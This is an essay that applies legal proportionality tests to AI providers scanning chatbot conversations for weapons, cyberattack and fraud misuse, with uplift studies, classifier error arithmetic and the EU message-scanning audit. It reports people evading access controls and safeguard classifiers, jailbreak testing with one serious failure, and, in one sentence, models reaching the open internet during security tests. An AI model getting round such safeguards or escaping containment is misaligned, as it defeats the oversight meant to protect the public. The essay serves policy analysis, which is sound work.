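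The objection about self-assessment is right, and is a good reason to distrust a proportionality assessment that nobody outside the company has seen. The claim that the questions don't suit companies is much weaker, because the GDPR and Canadian law already apply necessity and balancing tests to private firms. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), where a private employer had read an employee's chat messages, including some to his fiancée and brother. The Convention binds states, so the court faulted the Romanian courts for failing to protect him. It said they should have asked whether the employer had warned him, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and what consequences it had for him.

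Users also gain little protection by leaving one chatbot for another, because the providers of all five large chatbots that Christakis examined reserve the right to have people read conversations. Fraser and colleagues argue that current rules on companion chatbots don't address the imbalance of power between providers and users, and they propose an open-ended duty of care. Such a duty could lead to more scanning, because it would give providers a reason to monitor their users. That makes it more important to ask providers the four questions, with the burden of proof on them and someone else checking their answers.

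## Stating the aim and the evidence for the threat

Every later step of the test measures the scanning against its aim. If the aim is just "safety", nothing can count against the scanning, because almost any flag serves safety in some way, and nobody can show that a narrower measure would achieve enough safety without a stated target.

A testable aim names the harm, the people who would suffer it, the path from a conversation to that harm, and what scanning does to interrupt the path. For example:

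> We aim to protect the public from biological attack by stopping people without laboratory training from getting instructions for a known biological weapon from our model. The classifier finds such answers so that the system can withhold them.

An assessor can check this aim by asking whether untrained people gain much from the model and whether the classifier finds the answers that would help them. The aim also limits the measure, since it gives no reason for staff to read conversations or for the company to keep them for a month. A provider that wants to do either has to state a further aim, such as finding people who spread a weapons project over many sessions.

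Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the company's biology classifier the similarly narrow purpose of keeping novices from information that would put known, potentially catastrophic weapons within their reach. The report describes two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins with little interference from the classifier. They were working scientists studying novel compounds, so the classifier did not fail at its stated purpose. If that purpose were simply "safety", the same result would look like a gap in coverage and a reason to scan more.

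### The usual aims

| Aim | Who is protected | Path from conversation to harm | What is particular to its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | The public | The model explains a step the user could not manage alone | Real cases are very rare and the possible harm is enormous |
| Cyberattack | Owners and users of computer systems | The model writes or carries out the attack | Defenders make the same requests |
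| Violence against others | Often a particular person or place | The user reveals a plan, to which the model may add nothing | Refusing to answer does not remove the danger |
| Self-harm | The user | The user is in crisis, or the model's replies make it worse | The person scanned is the person protected |
| Child sexual abuse | Children | The user seeks abusive material or help in approaching a child | Software can match known images but has to infer grooming from text |
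| Fraud | People outside the conversation, or users of an app built on the model | The model writes or conducts the deception | Each message may look innocent |
| The provider's business | The provider and its customers | Someone steals an account, evades a ban or copies the model | Account and payment data may reveal more than the text |

Evidence that supports scanning for one aim does not support scanning for another. Proof that spies use a model to hack government ministries is a reason to look for attack code, but not for an employee to read a conversation about suicide. A provider that wants to look for people who intend violence after an attack such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada cannot justify doing so with studies of how well models explain virology.

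For weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, the assessor needs to know how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers call this uplift and usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

### Weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

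The model group did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore did not prove uplift, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so it could not rule out a doubling either. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result is a fair measure of the danger that scanning should reduce.

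The result is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Bad advice from the models explained some of the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is good evidence that a new trial could find more uplift, though the reanalysis did not test newer models in a laboratory.

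Written tests show larger effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is wrong unless success is rare. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the model group, or 2.7 times as many people. Another study, of biology tasks done on computers, found that models made novices about four times as accurate. A critique of it, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

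None of these results concerns nuclear or chemical weapons, and the laboratory trial tested only novices working alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that helping a group or an institution is a different threat.

Anthropic's five biology cases are about that other threat. They involve professional researchers, some with state funding, who got round the company's regional blocks to work on viruses and toxins. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Scientists may use a hidden connection simply because they want the best tools. The cases show that people evade access controls for sensitive research, but are weak evidence that anyone is building a weapon.

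### Cyberattack

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, a research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out, each a chain of steps, and gave half the participants AI tools. Most differences in completion between the two groups were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills.

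Unlike the biology trial, this one left the models' safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, so the result partly reflects those safeguards and may understate what a model without them would add. The trial also used mid-2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

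Documented attacks are stronger evidence of the threat than the trial. In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. They succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group. Its 2026 report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another intrusion by the same criminals, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

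These cases show that attackers have used models for substantive tasks in serious attacks, but not how many of those attacks would have happened without the models, or how much slower they would have been.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and designed the score themselves, so the figures reflect what Anthropic caught and are weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

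### Fraud

The most detailed recent evidence on fraud is a single case. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps, filled them with characters run by Claude, advertised the service as fully human, and charged users to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

The case shows the scale that a model makes possible, though Anthropic does not say how much money people lost. It also shows why the stated aim should include the path to harm. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A provider whose aim was "detecting fraudulent messages" would have missed it. To find it, Anthropic had to look at who ran the accounts and what the apps told their users.

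### How far to trust a provider's threat report

Only the provider can see most of what its users do, so its threat reports contain facts that nobody else has. But the provider chooses which cases to report, and Anthropic states its examples are the most notable cases, not typical misuse. An assessor needs to know how many cases the provider found over a given period and how many conversations it scanned to find them.

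The provider also has an interest in the conclusion. Anthropic ends its biology section by arguing that safe access to advanced capabilities requires identity checks and some data retention. Three months earlier, business customers had objected to its 30-day storage rule. One group in the cases did use a zero-retention service to hide its work, which gives the argument some support, but the company is still giving evidence for its own policy. It also has a reason to play down misuse, because every case shows its product helping someone do harm.

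Outside confirmation helps show that an attack happened. For example, Microsoft had already described how one espionage group in the report stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi. Such confirmation does not show what the model contributed, so the assessor should ask for the records behind any claim about that contribution.

### How courts rank aims

The CJEU has ranked aims most explicitly in cases about laws that make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court placed national security above every other aim, including fighting serious crime. A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it must limit the order to particular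 people or places. Ordinary crime justifies only milder interference.

The court applied the same strict standard to software that automatically analyses everyone's traffic and location data. It also required that the software use specific, reliable criteria and that a person check each match before the authorities act on it.

These rules bind states and cover data about communications, not the content. By analogy, though, scanning that treats every user as a possible suspect needs an aim near the top of the ranking. A provider may cite how terrible a biological attack would be, but it cannot claim national security as its own task, because EU law leaves that to the member states.

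The CJEU was once hostile to keeping everyone's data for any purpose. Verfassungsblog (2024) dates the change to the court's 2020 decisions, when it began to sort the data by security objective. In 2024 the court went further and allowed France to keep internet addresses to pursue online copyright infringement, provided that the way they were stored prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. The digital rights group EDRi, in *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, accuses the court of revising its own case law to rescue the French scheme. The court reasoned that a minor aim was enough because the interference was mild. A provider that scans for minor offences cannot use that reasoning, since what people write to a chatbot often reveals their private lives directly.

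The threat also has to be real. In a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the CJEU held that an interest must be "present and effective" and not hypothetical when the processing takes place. Burglaries and vandalism in the building met that condition, but the court added that past harm is not always required. A provider can therefore act before any harm has occurred if it can explain who might misuse its model and how, but a reference to "emerging threats" is not enough.

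### Severe harms that have not happened

AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud have already hurt people. No AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties is publicly known, and people disagree about how much scanning the risk of one can justify.

Providers have a case for acting early partly because proof of the threat takes so long to gather. METR (2026), a research group that took part in the biology trial, reports that the study took a team of four more than a year and that four leading models came out while it was running. Classifiers also take months to build, so a provider that waited for proof would get it too late, and the proof would be about models that people no longer use. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection.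 Anthropic says it could show that its 2025 models were well below the dangerous level but can no longer give that assurance.

Sceptics reply that a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of surveillance, because nobody can prove that it will not happen. They can also point out that most experts expected the trial to find more uplift than it did, and METR accepts that the result suggests a lower risk than previously thought. Laboratory skill is also not the only obstacle to an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

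The threat depends largely on how much of the difficulty lies in hands-on skill, which a text model can do little to supply, and how much in planning and fixing mistakes, where it can help. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives more weight to planning. That seems enough to call the danger foreseeable and to justify withholding weapons instructions, since a mistaken refusal usually means only that a student doesn't get an answer. It is a much weaker reason to store or read everyone's conversations, which burdens people now for a benefit that no one can yet estimate well. METR recommends deciding in advance which results should trigger safeguards, and a provider should also decide which results would lead it to narrow them.

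### When the purpose spreads

Once a provider scores every conversation, adding another category takes little extra work. Anthropic's September report shows several ways a system can expand beyond its original aim.

- **New harms.** The company recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It had good reason to, since a group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. But this is a new aim and needs its own assessment.
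- **New grounds for punishment.** Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. An investigation into biological misuse ended up enforcing a rule about where customers live.
- **Selection by identity.** Staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.
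- **Intelligence gathering.** Anthropic argues that what researchers inadvertently disclose can help governments prepare for threats. Collecting conversations for that purpose is hard to square with the CJEU's ruling that fighting crime is not a company's own interest.

It is easier to recognise when scanning spreads to minor offences. Suppose a provider builds a filter for nerve agents, extends it to home-made fireworks and then to recreational drugs, and begins closing accounts over the drugs. Each new target resembles the one before, but the evidence about mass-casualty weapons supports scanning only for nerve agents.

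*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests that if the law requires monitoring, automated scanning should be limited to pre-defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and the police should be barred from using the data for anything else, even if it reveals other offences. A provider can adopt the first limit without a law. The assessor should ask for a list of every category the system flags, including when the provider added each one and what evidence the provider had at the time. If most account bans come from categories that the original assessment did not cover, the provider is running a different measure from the one it justified.

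## Testing whether the scanning works

Suitability, the second step of the test, requires only that a measure contribute to its aim. A measure can pass while leaving much of the problem unsolved. A provider has to show that its classifiers stop or hinder some attempts to build a weapon, but not that they stop every one.

The CJEU applied a lenient test of suitability in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to the EU law under which governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. When officials checked the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five in six had been flagged by mistake. The court accepted that such errors limit a system's suitability but held that they did not make this one unsuitable. It relied heavily on the human check that followed each match.

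A provider that meets this standard still needs good figures for the later steps. Judging whether a less intrusive measure would work as well requires knowing roughly how much misuse the scanning catches and how many harmless conversations it flags.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Precision depends on the base rate (b), recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags.

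precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the real misuse that the classifier flags, and the denominator adds the false positives. When misuse is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on how small f is compared with b.

Suppose a hypothetical provider's users have 100 million conversations a day, 10 of which are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The provider's first classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it flags 9.5 of the real attempts and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in 10,500 is a real attempt. A second stage re-examines the flags and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 real attempts and 1,000 false positives, a precision of about 0.85%.

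If each conversation takes five minutes to review, the remaining flags require about 84 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven reviewers. Without the second stage, the provider would need more than a thousand. Even with it, reviewers read about 117 harmless conversations for every real attempt they find.

Reducing false positives would raise the final precision far more than improving recall would. If the first classifier caught all 10 attempts, the final precision would rise only to 0.89%. Cutting the false positives to a tenth would raise it to almost 8%.

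The second stage helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to wrongly flag the same harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate language-model classifier made more independent errors than two language-model classifiers did, even though all were trained on similar data. An assessor should therefore ask for test results from the whole cascade and not accept a figure calculated by multiplying the separate rates.

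### Moving the threshold

The table shows the same hypothetical provider with three settings of the second-stage threshold.

| Setting | True flags kept | False flags kept | Real attempts flagged per day | False positives per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 5.7 | 100 | 5.4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 8.6 | 1,000 | 0.85% |
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 9.3 | 5,000 | 0.19% |

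Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 2.85 more attempts a day and adds 900 false positives, or about 316 for each extra attempt caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches only 0.76 more and adds 4,000 false positives, or about 5,300 for each. The average precision at a given threshold doesn't show how many false positives came with the last few catches, so the provider should report how both numbers would change if it moved the threshold slightly in either direction.

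The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. A false positive does much less harm if it sends a question to a weaker model than if it shows a conversation to an employee, so a provider can reasonably flag more readily in the first case than in the second.

These rates are per conversation. Someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year has a 63% chance that the first classifier will flag at least one of them, and about a 1% chance that a flag will remain after the second stage at its middle setting. These figures assume that errors fall on users at random, but in practice they will fall mostly on people who write about biology or chemistry for work.

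Repetition also helps to catch real misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* describes earlier OpenAI research which found that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably have to question a model for weeks or months. A classifier that caught only 30% of that person's conversations would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of twenty if each detection were independent. Detections are rarely independent, because a classifier that misses one conversation will probably miss the next one on the same subject. The true chance lies between 30% and 99.9%, and a provider can measure it only by testing the classifier on whole projects instead of single prompts.

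### How rare is real misuse?

The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to establish, and some of the best evidence about it comes from an accident at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and the contractors who rate them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

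Anthropic later had a language model review everything those people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

At the hypothetical provider's base rate of one in 10 million, the 133 million exchanges would have included about 13 real attempts. If the contractors resembled ordinary users and the scan missed nothing, finding none would put the base rate below roughly one in 44 million. Neither assumption is safe, because outside vendors had vetted the contractors, though often poorly, and nobody knows what share of real attempts the later scan would catch. Still, the result suggests that the hypothetical example does not bias the test against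 scanning by assuming too low a base rate.

The accident also exposed a weakness that accuracy tests would miss. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero, however well they did in the laboratory. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely, and Zvi (2026), commenting on the company's disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was the right thing to worry about. An assessor should multiply recall by coverage, the share of relevant traffic on which the classifier runs. A classifier that catches 95% of attempts on 80% of the traffic catches 76% overall, if attempts are equally common in the other 20%.

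A second search shows how to check recall for rare events by looking for incidents the provider already knows about. After some of its models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and automated work. A simple first stage looked for signs such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample, and an earlier search had missed one of them because it did not include the right transcripts. A provider can run the same check on user traffic by planting test conversations and counting how many reach a reviewer.

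### Published accuracy of weapons classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues give the fullest public figures for a weapons classifier in use. Their final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flags 0.05% of traffic. In a month of real traffic, its first-stage probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The version Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to the cost of running the model. The new system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the previous design.

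A flag rate of 0.05% would still mean 50,000 flags among 100 million exchanges. If 10 of those exchanges were real attempts and the system flagged all 10, its precision would be 0.02%, far below the hypothetical provider's 0.85%. That precision may be acceptable for a system that only withholds an answer, but such flags would be a very poor basis for reading conversations or reporting people.

Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They found one serious failure, a method that worked on more than five of the questions. No tester got answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The rate of serious failures was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of the system. Because this rate is based on a single failure, the true rate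 could plausibly be five times higher, which would exceed the older system's measured rate. The test is therefore good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to defeat than its predecessor.

None of these results measures what share of real misuse the scanning catches. The closest is a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from the testers, in which the best version of the probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of attacks. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, so the flag rate for scientists is higher than the low overall rate.

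Classifiers for the strongest models are deliberately much less precise. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model's very broad biology filter let the company release it weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a better classifier. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it, so the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Users could then ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

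If the new classifier still catches what the old one caught, the update is strong evidence that most of the original blocks did little for safety. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall figure from before or after the change. Without both figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier improved or merely became more permissive. For cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for its predecessor because the newer model is more capable, and accepted that it would block some benign work.

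Outside tests give a rough idea of how much the results vary:

- Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, put 73 harmless science questions, phrased as a novice might ask them, to models from four companies. On the quantitative ones, Google's and Meta's models scored very high and ChatGPT was partly useful. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and apparently refused some questions by mistake.
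- LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a company's blog post, found that freely available classifiers tended to miss threats. One of them scored zero at its worst threshold. Many were built for weapons in general and not for biology, so the test was a hard one, but a small provider that installs such a classifier can't assume that it works.
- *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how three Claude models responded to biological sequences, some of them toxins. Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences, Sonnet 5 with 83% and 38%, and Haiku 4.5 with none of either.

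In the last of these tests, measured recall changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether a refusal to engage counted as detecting a hazard. Both ways of counting are defensible, because a refusal keeps information from the user but doesn't show that the model recognised the danger. Two providers' figures are therefore comparable only if both counted refusals in the same way.

### The European audit of message scanning

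No regulator has published an audit of how well AI providers' scanning works. The closest example is the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse in 2023 and 2024. That regulation, which permitted the scanning, required companies to report their errors every year and the Commission to assess whether the regulation was proportionate.

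Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo sent in figures. None used the Commission's standard form, which they said had arrived too late, and they calculated their errors in different ways.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, by all flagged items |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items and accounts restored after appeal, by all items acted on |
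| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed, by appeals (none by none) |
| Microsoft | None | None | Data "insufficient" for a rate |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action, by all such cases |

Google's figure is one minus precision, and covers only the matching of files against known abuse images. Meta's depends on which users appeal. Users appealed against about 254,500 of Meta's 3.6 million decisions in 2023 and won about 11,600 times, so the company could equally have reported that 4.6% of the decisions it re-examined were wrong. LinkedIn reported a rate of 0%, but calculated it by dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Microsoft reversed its decision on 34 items but gave no rate.

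No company reported recall or gave separate error figures for each technology. Separate figures matter because the technologies differ greatly. The report cites an estimate of no more than one false positive in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, which matches known images, while Yubo's grooming detector, like AI providers' classifiers for weapons or violence, has to draw inferences from text. A provider therefore can't show that such a classifier is accurate by citing the accuracy of image matching.

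The Commission's account repeats a statement that one classifier for new abuse images can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". This is a mistake, because precision also depends on how common abuse material is among the scanned items. Both figures can be true only if at least one scanned item in eleven is abusive. Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as abuse material. At that base rate, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.27%, even with perfect recall.

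The evidence on results was no better. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, which passes them on to police in the country concerned. The centre counted about 951,000 reports concerning the EU in 2024, while member states counted about 709,000. Member states listed 22,473 identified children that year, but 19,344 were in Germany, whose statistics include cases unrelated to the internet. Denmark received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction figures, 4 and 14 respectively for 2024, came solely from the centre's reports. The Commission concluded that it could not establish "a clear link" between convictions and the companies' reports.

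The European Commission found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, but added that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It argued that judging the number of rescued children against a numerical standard would be inappropriate, given what abuse does to a child. It also said that scanning appeared to make a significant contribution, because police had identified thousands of children and companies had removed millions of images. The companies had not told the Commission whether they used the least intrusive technology or had carried out a data protection impact assessment.

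Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance in *Chat control evaluation report*. He argues that legislators who limit a right must show that the limit is necessary and works, so missing data should count against them. He adds that a system that produces 709,000 reports without a known number of convictions burdens the police with noise, and that error rates of 13% to 20% expose innocent people's messages to company moderators.

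Breyer is right about the burden of proof. The Commission cannot rely as heavily as it does on both of its sentences, because if the data are too poor to answer the question, the absence of bad signs in them means very little. Some of his other points are weaker. The Commission remarks that its error figures leave out human review. The figures therefore describe the software before reviewers correct it, and fewer errors should reach the police, but Breyer takes the remark to mean that the software is even less accurate than it appears. He also cites an error rate of 50% to 75% from the German police and a former EU commissioner without saying what it measures. Sweden told the Commission that some reports it receives describe nothing illegal under Swedish law, and a rate that counted those reports as errors would be a poor measure of whether the software recognised the image.

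The Commission has the better case on the narrow question of suitability, at least for known images. Companies found and removed illegal material, which contributes to the aim. The Commission has much less evidence on grooming and almost none on the size of the benefit, which has to be weighed in the balancing step.

Politicians renewed the law without waiting for better data. According to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), the law lapsed on 3 April 2026, and most members of the European Parliament who voted in July opposed renewing it, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it. The member states approved the renewal on 23 July. Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks* reported that the law now runs until 8 April 2028.

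### Where blocked users go

If one model refuses to help someone, they can try another. The benefit of blocking is therefore how much less help they get elsewhere than the first model would have given. If an equally capable model answers the question, the provider has avoided contributing to the harm and protected its reputation, but it hasn't made the public safer.

Anthropic describes several such moves in its September 2026 threat report. A researcher who was planning work on a bird flu virus with pandemic potential used only the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. If so, moving the researcher to weaker models was a partial success. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, but its judgement fits what those models could do.

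Bans worked less well against people who already had what they needed. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service and ran the finished system on local models, so closing the account did not stop it. The group in Yemen that wrote rocket guidance software had built a simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude. If a provider detects a project after months of work, the ban has probably prevented less than it appears to, and the provider should record how far the work had got.

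Displacement matters least when a model is well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, blocking misuse on that model prevents some of it instead of moving it elsewhere, but this no longer holds once a rival without similar safeguards catches up or anyone can download an equally good model. Richter's results suggest that users can already get fuller answers to harmless questions by switching companies, but they don't show that the same is true of dangerous questions. People may also split the work among several models so that each part looks harmless. *2025 in Review*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, lists safeguards against this among the group's plans for 2026.

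Some people will also evade classifiers deliberately, and no published recall figure holds for an expert with enough time.

Displacement and evasion seldom make a measure legally unsuitable, since a measure only has to contribute to its aim. But they reduce its benefit, and an assessment should estimate by how much. One way is to give a set of blocked requests to the best freely available alternative models under controlled conditions and have experts judge how much those models help.

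### What evidence of prevented harm would look like

Providers usually report how many accounts they banned and requests they blocked. These figures measure enforcement activity, not how much harm the scanning prevented. A blocked request may have come from a student, and a banned account may have belonged to someone who could never have built anything dangerous.

Even a confirmed case of misuse may not be a prevented attack. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's biology cases before publication. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Koblentz, who read the same cases, was far less sure. The Yemeni rocket seems to have failed its field test after Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but nothing shows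 that this caused the failure.

Comparing outcomes with and without scanning would give better evidence. For weapons and cyberattacks, researchers could randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a model with its safeguards on, or the same model with them off, and measure how far each group gets on a safe substitute task. The earlier biology trial ran without classifiers and the cyberattack trial ran with safeguards on, so neither shows how much the safeguards prevent. If people using the model with safeguards did no better than those using only the internet, while people using it without safeguards did much better, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards work. It would not show how many real attackers exist.

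Changes in the scanning system allow an easier comparison. Anthropic ran an unplanned experiment when contractor traffic went without filters for eleven months. The later review found no clear misuse that the classifiers would have stopped, so the measured benefit of filtering that group was about zero. A provider could learn more by checking for misuse before and after each planned change of threshold, using the same detection method both times. Otherwise, a more sensitive classifier will find more misuse even if the actual amount hasn't changed.

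Scanning for planned violence needs different evidence, because an AI's refusal to help does not stop someone who already has a weapon. The evidence should show whether the police found a real plan, whether they already knew about it, and whether the person could have carried it out. A provider learns this only if the police report back, so it should ask them to do so for every referral and count the referrals that produced no useful result. The European companies sent hundreds of thousands of reports a year under a system that did not reliably trace their outcomes, and the Commission could not later connect the reports to those outcomes.

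## Comparing less intrusive alternatives

Scanning that works can still fail the third step of the test, necessity, but only if an alternative would interfere less with people's rights and achieve the aim about as well. Deleting every conversation the moment it ends is much less intrusive than storing them all for a month, but it would not help a provider find people who spread their work on a weapons project over several weeks.

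### How well must an alternative work?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court counts a less intrusive alternative only if it is clearly as effective in every respect and does not shift the burden onto other people or the public. Few alternatives meet this standard. For example, a provider that identified one extra attacker a year by storing conversations could reject every alternative that would have missed that person.

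Canada's Supreme Court used a looser formula in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). To prevent identity theft, Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and kept the photographs in a database. Members of a religious colony believed the Bible forbade photographs, so they offered to carry licences without photographs, marked as invalid for identification. The majority held that an alternative need only achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner", but rejected the colony's offer because it would have left some extra risk of fraud. A dissenting judge pointed out that about 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so were not in the database. Even a looser formula gives people little protection if a court rejects any alternative that is less effective than the original measure.

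Under EU law, the test is whether a less intrusive alternative would reasonably work "just as effectively", and the CJEU has considered cost in applying it. In *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), it upheld fingerprints in passports partly because iris recognition was less mature and considerably more expensive. But legislators must first look for alternatives. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the court struck down rules requiring publication of the name of every individual who received EU farm subsidies, because the institutions had not properly considered narrower versions, such as publishing only the names of people who received large sums.

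An assessor can avoid much of this dispute by recording the shortfall as a number. If an alternative stops 88 attempts where the present system stops 90, it probably fails a strict necessity test, but the assessor can then consider at the balancing step whether stopping two more attempts justifies the extra interference. If the assessment rejects the alternative only as "less effective", readers can't see how small the difference is.

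The burdens of each alternative need the same care, because it matters who bears them. Users may lose features or get more refusals, and a victim may suffer because a less intrusive system missed an attacker. The provider's own expenses should count for less unless they are large. Anthropic accepted a 23.7% increase in running costs for its 2025 weapons classifiers, so it could hardly call a less intrusive design unreasonable for adding 5%.

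### Scoring the options

The comparison has three parts:

1. List the alternatives, including narrower versions of the present system and the option of doing nothing beyond what the model already does.
2. Score each on protection, intrusion and cost. Protection is the share of real attempts it stops. Intrusion covers how many people it affects, who can read their text, how long anyone keeps it and what can happen to them as a result.
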